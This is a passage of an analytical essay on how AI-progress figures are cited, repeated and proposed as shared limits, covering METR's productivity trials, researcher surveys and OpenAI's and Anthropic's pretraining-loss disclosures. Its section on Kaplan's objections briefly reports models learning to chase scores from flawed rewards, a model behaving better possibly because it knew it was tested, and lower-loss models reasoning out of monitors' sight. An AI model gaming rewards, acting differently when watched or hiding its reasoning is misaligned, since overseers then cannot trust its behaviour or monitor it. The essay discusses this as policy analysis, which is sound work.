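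| METR's time horizons | Probable | Strong | Strong | False consensus among forecasts, few cascades |
| AI incident count | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Short cascade from the AI Index |

The survey claim is the worst case, because campaigners chose the question with the highest answers and some later writers copied them without checking the data. The 10²⁶ threshold is nearly the opposite, because later drafters knew they were copying it. Only someone who doesn't know its history would mistake its repeated use for agreement among experts.

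Invention is more common than citation bias in these cases, mainly because there is so little rival evidence to ignore. When a rival figure exists, people often omit it, as they do with the survey's later date for full automation and the OECD's larger count of incidents.

Nobody appears to have mapped the citations behind any AI risk figure as Greenberg did for his medical claim. The nearest study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), maps collaboration instead. It covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences and records who wrote papers with whom. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. This may help explain why objections spread poorly, since the people most inclined to question an extinction figure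 seldom work with those who produce it. But Roytburg and Miller left citations out because they considered them a noisy sign of influence, so we can't tell from their results who repeats whose claims. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) measured how fast the safety literature had grown since 2015.

Even a citation map of those conferences would miss most of the repetition, which happens in news articles, web pages, reports and preprints. The remaining evidence comes from individual chains of repeated claims that somebody traced, often because something had gone wrong in them. These chains show that people copied claims without checking, but not how often, and they probably make careless copying look more common than it is.

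### METR's productivity trial

METR's work can be used to test for selective citation. Its time-horizon chart points to rapid progress, while its 2025 trial of AI coding tools found that they slowed people down. Because both come from METR, greater trust in the source can't explain why someone would cite one and ignore the other.

For the trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced programmers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's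 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use AI if they didn't expect it to help. They completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and reported their own times.

The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. That estimate is imprecise because there were so few developers, and its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer.

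Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warned against concluding that AI was useless for other work, and said later models might well speed up the same developers.

The chart and the trial are compatible, because an AI could do well under the chart's conditions and still hinder people under the trial's. For the chart, METR has AI agents work alone on tasks that a computer can score, and compares them with people who are new to the material. In the trial, people worked on code they knew very well and had to meet their projects' high standards.

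Many people still treated the results as conflicting. According to The Star, optimists used the chart to argue that human-level AI was close, people worried about AI used it as a warning of catastrophe, and sceptics took the trial as proof that the AI coding revolution was mostly hype. Fortune presented the trial as a challenge to the "dominant narrative" that AI makes workplaces more efficient, but a trial of 16 programmers is weak evidence about workplaces in general.

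METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that these ten took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out a slowdown.

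METR doesn't trust these numbers, because developers had become unwilling to give up AI for an experiment. Some refused to join if they had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Some developers worked on other things while their AI agents ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

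When developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, the trial understates the benefit of AI. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial will show a saving of only 17%. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the method as "now unreliable".

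Writers soon misreported the follow-up in several ways. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. A missed minus sign would explain the mistake, which METR had made easier by reporting "a speedup of -18%". Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objected to posts that announced an 18% productivity boost. Those posts ignored METR's warnings and confused time saved with productivity, since taking 18% less time means finishing 22% more work per hour. The Star reported that METR now put the real effect at a speed-up of probably about 20%. That was a firmer claim than METR had made, and the figure fits only the ten returning developers. When TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*,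 reanalysed the data for the whole group, the speed-up was 6%.

Other people missed the update at first. One blogger, in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, remembered the first result being "all over the place" but found the February update only some time after it came out.

All this fits selective citation, but nobody has measured how common it is. One could measure it by collecting every document that cites either result in support of a general view of AI progress and counting how many mention both. The article in The Star mentions both, so some writers do report the two results together.

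METR has since published more findings that people could use selectively. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group surveyed. The median respondent also recalled that AI was making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among its 16 developers. The survey covered different people and this question was about value, not speed, but the gap is a good reason to be wary of such recollections.

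In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) cited Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa inferred that AI coding agents had more than doubled what a researcher there gets done. Kwa noted at the top of the post that others at METR disagreed. People can now cite work from METR for a slowdown, a modest speed-up or a doubling.

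### Shared funders, colleagues and premises

Whether repetition produced a false consensus depends on whether the sources are independent, and the four main curators and the AI Futures Project have much in common.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, heads the list of donors in Epoch AI's *Our Funding*. The current and earlier versions of *Our Funding* together list about $48 million in support from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026. Staff at Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main donor, were also among those who praised Epoch's estimates as inputs to their own forecasts.

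Open Philanthropy also helped pay for the AI Impacts survey. So did the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. METR names the same fund among its supporters, and Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. METR's other donors are more varied and include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, as well as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

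Ajeya Cotra's roles at METR and Epoch are one personal tie. Another is Anthony Aguirre of Metaculus, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn, Max Tegmark and others. METR shares a Berkeley coworking space with various AI safety groups, and the AI Futures Project is one floor above, according to The Star.

Critics suspect that these connections influence the results. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, told Scientific American that more people were reconsidering "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for AI. Several of these funders support effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she had written one of the best pieces on why AI might not drive humanity extinct, and that beliefs at AI Impacts were "more all over the place than people think".

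Grace also has some evidence on whether the organisers' reputation attracts worried respondents. In 2022 she sent invitations under several combinations of names and logos, including those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. AI Impacts reports that response rates were similar across the logos, at 8% to 9% before reminders. Grace doesn't claim this was a careful experiment, since she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time.

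METR has mainly had to defend its independence from AI companies, whose money it says it doesn't take. Barnes explained that METR was once open to donations from the companies' employees, within limits, but it now says it can't accept them. It still needs the companies' cooperation to test models before release. If that dependence affects METR's work, it probably does so in a different direction than the views of safety-minded donors would.

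The slowdown trial is the best evidence that METR's surroundings don't determine its findings. METR published the result even though it was awkward for anyone who expected AI to automate research soon, including people in METR's own building. Shared funders and colleagues more plausibly affect which questions people study and which assumptions nobody thinks to challenge.

### How much five related sources are worth

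A simple formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra sources. Suppose *n* sources estimate the same quantity and their errors are typically the same size. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two sources, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging independent sources divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical squared size, by *n*. With correlated sources, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The sources are therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

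effective number of sources = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For five sources with a correlation of 0.6, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5.

| Correlation between errors | Five sources count as | A thousand sources count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.6 figure is illustrative. Nobody has measured how closely these organisations' errors are correlated, and nobody can yet measure this for their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

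Shared funding is a poor guide to whether two sources would be wrong together. Epoch and METR share a donor, but that is no reason to expect a wrong parameter count at Epoch to coincide with an incorrectly timed task at METR. Errors are probably much more correlated between Epoch's forecast and Kumar and Manning's, which extrapolate from the same database, and most correlated between METR's estimates and the prediction markets that settle according to them.

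The formula also applies only to sources that estimate the same thing, and most of these don't. Someone who cites the survey, the compute trend, Metaculus and METR's chart as four sources for "AGI soon" is combining a poll of opinions, a measure of computing power, a crowd forecast and a set of test results. All four are relevant, but only the survey and Metaculus give dates, and they define the event differently.

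### Evidence that the agreement is real

Correlated sources can still be right, and some of the findings have held up when checked. The AI Impacts survey's 5% median for an extremely bad outcome was the same in all three published waves, even though the last drew on six publication venues instead of two. AI Impacts also compared respondents in industry with those in academia, and compared respondents by where they had studied, and every group's median was at least 5%.

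Some groups were less likely to respond, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the result by much. Women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so more answers from this group would probably have made the results more pessimistic.

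These checks show that one questionnaire gives repeatable answers. They are much weaker evidence that its wording is neutral, because a question that leads people to give higher numbers will do so every year and in every group. People with rather different views may also settle on five per cent because it is a convenient round number.

METR's trend has a similar kind of support. The outside reanalyses that confirmed it used METR's own data, so a mistake in METR's analysis is unlikely, but they don't show that a different set of tasks would give the same trend. OpenAI's and Google's internal figures are closer to an independent check, and they were much less favorable to AI.

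Compute estimates can be checked more strictly, because a developer can disclose the true number. Estimates for GPT-3 proved accurate, but those for Claude apparently did not. OpenAI's researchers and Epoch both found that training compute grew exponentially, but at very different rates, so the evidence for rapid growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular doubling time.

### Surveys by other groups

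The best check on claims about researchers' opinions is a survey by people who chose their own sample and questions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports one, run from University College London in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had written recent AI papers on a preprint site, and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, about 50% more than AI Impacts had in 2023.

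The response rate depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which includes everyone who started. AI Impacts gives 4% for the same survey, which matches the share in the final analysis. AI Impacts' own survey had a higher response rate by either measure, as 15% of the people contacted answered at least one question and 14% reached the end. AI Impacts also criticised the London team for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed surveys. The paper gives an innocent reason, that the team kept only people who had ticked "yes" on a consent form.

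The two groups disagree most about what to ask. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote a response, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

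The ranking depends on how the team sorted the answers. It had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives up to 10.4%, about the same as the largest category. That total is generous because one answer could fall into several categories and some worries about alignment concern today's systems. But the team did combine four kinds of misuse, and reported that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one.

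The 3% figure is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. But Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* soon overstated the finding by answering its headline question with "Our survey suggests not". This survey asked respondents for their greatest worry, so it can't show that the other 97% were unconcerned. The simplification began close to the original survey, as it did with AI Impacts' "chance of human extinction".

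On the broader questions, the two surveys gave fairly similar results. In the London survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and only 9% thought the risks are greater. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were hopeful too. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a third survey, by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. Three teams with different questionnaires therefore found that the field is hopeful on the whole and that many people in it take the risks seriously, which is stronger evidence than another year of the same survey would be.

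The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a smaller survey for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, about 20% of them from students and 67% from people based mainly in academia. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. When asked to choose, 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

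Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people. About 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and a little over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, who chose both to take the survey and to answer questions on that topic. The answers also predate the advances of 2026.

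The Decoder nevertheless reported the finding under a headline about what "most AI researchers" think of language models and AGI. Campaigners made the same leap in the opposite direction with "half of AI researchers". The sceptical sources overlap too. Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the AI Impacts survey in Scientific American, was one of the 24 members of the AAAI panel. O'Donovan and colleagues cite the panel's survey as an example of a better approach.

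### Whether extinction probabilities belong in policy

Even a perfectly representative survey would not show whether researchers' guesses about extinction are any good. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in a 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. They considered three ways of estimating a risk. Insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past cases of AI causing extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI would destroy humanity. The third way is personal judgement, which people have reason to trust when a forecaster has a good record on similar questions, but no one has a record on extinction from AI.

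Waiting wouldn't show who was right either. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 5% chance and another gives it 0.5%. Humanity's survival would be only about 1.05 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first (0.995 / 0.95).

Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because they are all missing the same evidence and may share the same mistakes. If the errors of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey had a correlation of even 0.3, again an illustrative number, their average would be only about as accurate as that of three independent forecasters. A large sample shows precisely what researchers think without making their average guess much more accurate.

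Grace partly answers this by pointing out that governments will act on somebody's guesses anyway. She adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge, but agrees that a trustworthy quantitative model would be preferable. AI Impacts calls the survey's forecasts "rough estimates" and recommends that people respond with more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers.

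The two sides are closer than the titles of their articles suggest, since neither thinks that 5% is a measurement of the risk. They differ on whether a rough number is better than none. If the risk of extinction is 5%, a costly rule that cuts it by a tenth removes half a percentage point, which would justify an enormous expense. If the risk is 0.05%, the benefit is a hundred times smaller. A government that would adopt the rule in the first case but not the second needs to know which number is right, and it can't learn that from the survey. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like this. They recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as those that would be useful even if the risk were negligible. Grace's argument works better for deciding what to investigate, because widespread concern among researchers is a reason to look into a danger even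 when none of them can say how large it is.

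## Did shared figures help people coordinate?

A shared number can be useful even to people who doubt it. Companies that distrust each other can argue about one quantity instead of comparing impressions, legislators can write a rule around it, and everyone can see when it changes. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations became a focal point as successive American laws adopted it.

### Moore's law and the chip industry's roadmap

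The best-known precedent is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. In the 1990s the American chip industry began publishing a roadmap that assumed components would keep shrinking, and manufacturers in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan later joined in. For each coming generation of chips, the roadmap gave a year and the dimensions engineers would have to reach, and marked the problems nobody yet knew how to solve.

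Making a chip takes machines, chemicals and design software from many companies. A supplier whose machine is ready three years before the matching chemicals loses money, so each company needs to know which year the others are planning for. Companies could find that year in the roadmap, which would have been useful even if some other schedule had been slightly better.

A forecast used this way may make itself true. Carver Mead, the engineer who coined the name "Moore's law", said in a 1992 talk that it had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies that moved more slowly fell behind. The steady line on the Moore's law chart therefore partly reflects what the industry had agreed to pay for.

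The chip industry's roadmap is a weaker precedent for an agreement to slow AI development. Chip companies gained by keeping to the roadmap's schedule as long as their suppliers did too, so it needed little policing. If AI companies agreed on a limit, each would gain by secretly exceeding it while the others held back. A well-known number would help them choose the limit, but each company would also need a way to check that the others were complying.

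### The September proposals

In 2026 several groups proposed "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, in one country or internationally. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on the tools needed for pacing. Any such plan needs a way to tell whether an AI exceeds the specified level.

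On 6 September, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted a statement in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped for voluntary slowdowns until companies had "shared safety bars". A week later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* then proposed tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

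Anthropic explained its methods so that other companies could copy them, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. One figure made the headline of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. To calculate that share, a company has to decide when an AI is leading and when it is only collaborating. Two companies that work in the same way could draw that line differently and report quite different shares.

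Computing power is easier to check, and Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also planned to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's. They could settle some disputes about the 26% figure, but only if they applied the same definition at every company.

### Pretraining loss and OpenAI's proposed limit

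OpenAI's proposal in November used a different quantity. Language models first learn to predict text one token at a time, and a later stage of reinforcement learning teaches them to solve problems and act as assistants. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage. For each token, one takes the probability *p* that the model had given to the token that actually came next:

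loss = average of −ln *p*

Suppose a model gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 0.80. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.2, as if the model were choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

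In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued for using perplexity as a common measure and published OpenAI's own results, although they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Pachocki also proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

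According to 机器之心, Pachocki favours loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, is harder to saturate than an ordinary test, and can be measured before the riskier reinforcement learning begins. It may also give early warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, a model would match Astra's loss by giving the right token a probability of 47% every time, and would reach a loss of 0.69 by giving it 50%.

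Nobody can tell from a difference of three percentage points what the new model will be able to do. Pachocki admits not knowing which abilities would appear. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining that no one had predicted where on the scale each ability would fall.

People could see from the published numbers that something had changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued from the November model, OpenAI would reach a loss of 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four months. At the old rate,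 it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in nearly two and a half years.

A limit shared between companies would also need a shared way to calculate loss. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If a model treats a word as one token and gives it a probability of 1 in 16, the loss is 2.77. If it splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, it has predicted the word equally well, but the average loss is 1.39. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for it.

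It is harder to agree on the text. Each company tested its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. That comparison also depends on whether they measure the absolute or the percentage fall in loss. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.172, from GPT-4o to its unreleased model, while Anthropic's fell by 0.054, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to its own unreleased model. OpenAI's absolute fall was about three times as large, but both losses fell by about 19%.

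### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's losses too. The reply calls loss "an excellent research tool" but gives three objections to using it as a limit. To show what loss misses, it uses the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). Epoch combines many tests into this score by estimating an ability for each AI model, and a difficulty and a slope for each test:

expected test score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

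Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses. Epoch can therefore compare two models that took different tests, provided enough other models link those tests. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Anthropic uses its own version, called AECI. 机器之心 reports these figures.

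| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This seems to be a decisive argument against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki wrote "and other measurements", so the disagreement is partly about how heavily a limit should rely on loss.

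The next objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse. It could change how it reduces the learning rate at the end of training, add other training goals, or let the format of the test text drift from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the company would lose little by doing this. To get a lower ECI score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie. Under a limit, developers want to look weak, so both kinds of cheating would be the opposite of training on METR-like tasks to lengthen a model's time horizon.

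Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits of its four latest models, the larger models misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 from smallest to largest. But these are only four models from one company, and the largest was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

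There is also a risk on the other side, because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the AI systems that do the monitoring to improve too. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, mentions another problem with a pretraining cap. Companies could use the wait to find better ways to train, and might then advance very quickly when the limit was lifted.

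Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add the ECI, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. This combination covers more, but it also gives the companies more to disagree about.

| Measure | When it is known | Who can check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | The developer; outsiders roughly | Better algorithms need less of it |
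| Pretraining loss | Before reinforcement learning | The developer or embedded evaluators | Leaves out later training |
| ECI | After training | Anyone who can test the model | Arrives late and depends on the tests |
| AI's share of research | While the company works | The developer or embedded evaluators | Depends on what counts as leading |

### Whether measurement changed what anyone did

In July 2026 a researcher who had built one of METR's test tasks argued on LessWrong that the time-horizon chart had mainly helped the wrong people. Safety researchers used it to plan their work, but the most widely read pieces that cited it were not especially about safety. *The Atlantic* used it as evidence that AI was not a bubble. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia, citing METR, wrote in January that "if there's one exponential curve to bet on", it was the performance of AI agents on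 long tasks. The researcher thought the chart had probably increased investment in AI and, on balance, the risk.

The Sequoia partners extended the trend and projected that by 2037 agents would complete tasks that would take a person a century. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 200,000 hours, more than 6,000 times as long as METR's longest task at the time of its spring measurements. They also wrote that agents would do such work "reliably", but METR's seven-month doubling time is for the length of tasks that AI completes half the time.

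The author's best counterargument was that governments also learn from the chart. But the example was an advocacy group's article calling for stronger safeguards, which shows that campaigners found the chart useful, but not that any official acted on it. The author preferred tests that show a developer what to fix, such as whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

A commenter replied that METR had published the chart in March 2025, after the models on it came out, so it couldn't have caused the trend it showed. The commenter added that AI scaling laws are closer to physics than to Moore's law because they don't depend on anyone's will. The first point holds for the models on the original chart, but the chart could have influenced models built since. The second point is weaker, because investors still have to decide whether to pay for the computing power that a scaling law says will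 improve a model. The chart could influence that decision, though nobody has shown how much it has affected investment.

Some decisions have a documented link to a common measure. The clearest example is the compute thresholds that several laws share, although their link to Epoch's data is circumstantial. Anthropic also adopted Epoch's index, building an internal version and using it as a focal point to compare OpenAI's models with its own. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one.

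OpenAI's disclosure also seems to have encouraged Anthropic's. Companies rarely publish their losses, but Anthropic published its own twelve days after OpenAI, and Kaplan called this "responding in kind". Between the two disclosures, Don't Worry About the Vase had called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish theirs. Kaplan thought loss was a poor limit but published it because OpenAI had, which is good evidence that a shared measure can change behaviour even when people disagree about its value.

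So far, shared figures have changed what companies disclose, and disclosure is much easier than slowing down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. 机器之心 reports the delay as voluntary and doesn't connect it to any loss or index value. Companies may be willing to slow down for a while without a shared number, but they would have more need for one if they wanted to know whether a rival had slowed down too.

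### Agreeing on a number but not on its meaning

People who accept the same measurement can still draw opposite conclusions from it. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) accepts that OpenAI's loss began falling faster in early 2026 but offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI, after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated and used computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the fast decline is partly a one-off, and OpenAI might not reach 0.70 within months.

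METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed led to a similar dispute. AP (2026) reported the estimate the same day, under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. METR thought AI assistance had caused most of the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread, a comment posted after METR's assessment points out that OpenAI's ECI scores also began rising twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores began rising faster only in late 2025, so it may simply have had the same one-time speedup later.

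The cause of the acceleration matters more for policy than its measured size. If AI is speeding up its own development, progress may keep accelerating, and there is a strong case for limits. If the acceleration came from a single delayed improvement at Anthropic, the company's progress should settle at the new rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain.

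Whether progress sped up can depend on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration that October. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also examined an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual programming tasks, and found that a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at those tasks and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other measures may therefore overstate how broad the acceleration was.

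### What a shared number costs

A target can lose its meaning, as happened with the names of chip generations. Engineers once named each generation after a physical dimension. Companies kept lowering the number in the name after the dimensions had stopped shrinking as fast, so no important part of a "7-nanometre" chip is seven nanometres long. Buyers could still compare chips by speed and power use, but regulators who set a limit on loss would have no such easy check if loss stopped tracking ability, because the tests that could reveal the problem come after more training.

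A shared number can also draw attention away from things that are hard to measure. Lorica thinks that how much of the work of building new models AI does, and how well people can monitor them, deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. Both are harder to chart. Kinniment and colleagues say in the title of their November update that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". If companies negotiate mainly over loss because figures for it exist, their agreement could leave out the abilities that originally worried them.

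Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, went further and argued that limiting models is the wrong approach. Developers would keep improving their methods under the limit, and a rival who stole those methods could end the slowdown abruptly. Stein-Perlman would rather cap companies' computing power or require delays before they use new models. Kaplan also raises the possibility of a company waiting some days before using a new internal model for AI research. Companies wouldn't need to know exactly how capable a model is to apply a waiting period, so they could agree on one without first settling which measure is best.

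Any fixed limit will go out of date, as the 10²⁶ threshold has begun to. A limit based on loss would have allowed a 22-point rise in ability between GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released eleven months apart. Pachocki's plan calls for successive limits, which would help if developers could agree on each new one. That may be difficult because a company comfortably under the old limit has a reason to keep it.

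## How curators can manage their influence

Curators choose what to print on a chart, how to describe a result and how prominently to announce a mistake, though they can't control who quotes their figures. Several have become more careful about these choices since their figures became famous.

### METR's corrections

METR keeps a dated list of changes beneath its time-horizon chart. It also links to the code and data, keeps the original version of the chart beside the revised one, and names some recent models it hadn't measured, so that readers don't mistake a missing model for a weak one. In the entry for 3 March 2026, METR wrote that it had corrected a "regularization mistake", but didn't give the mistake's size or direction.

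METR explained the mistake in a separate note. Its software used *regularisation*, a penalty added to a statistical fit to discourage extreme values. The penalty applied to steep curves, so success appeared to fall too gradually as tasks got longer. Most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its 50% horizon, and a flatter curve through that evidence falls to 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks. If the fitted curve falls to 50% at 10 hours, that is the model's horizon. A flatter curve fitted to the same results might fall to 50% at 12 hours, making the horizon 20% longer.

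Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so a model now at 12 hours could have been at 15 before. The change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but the penalty had tended to shorten weak models' horizons and lengthen strong models', which made the trend slightly too steep. METR then looked for other choices that might matter and published what it found. For example, leaving out publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

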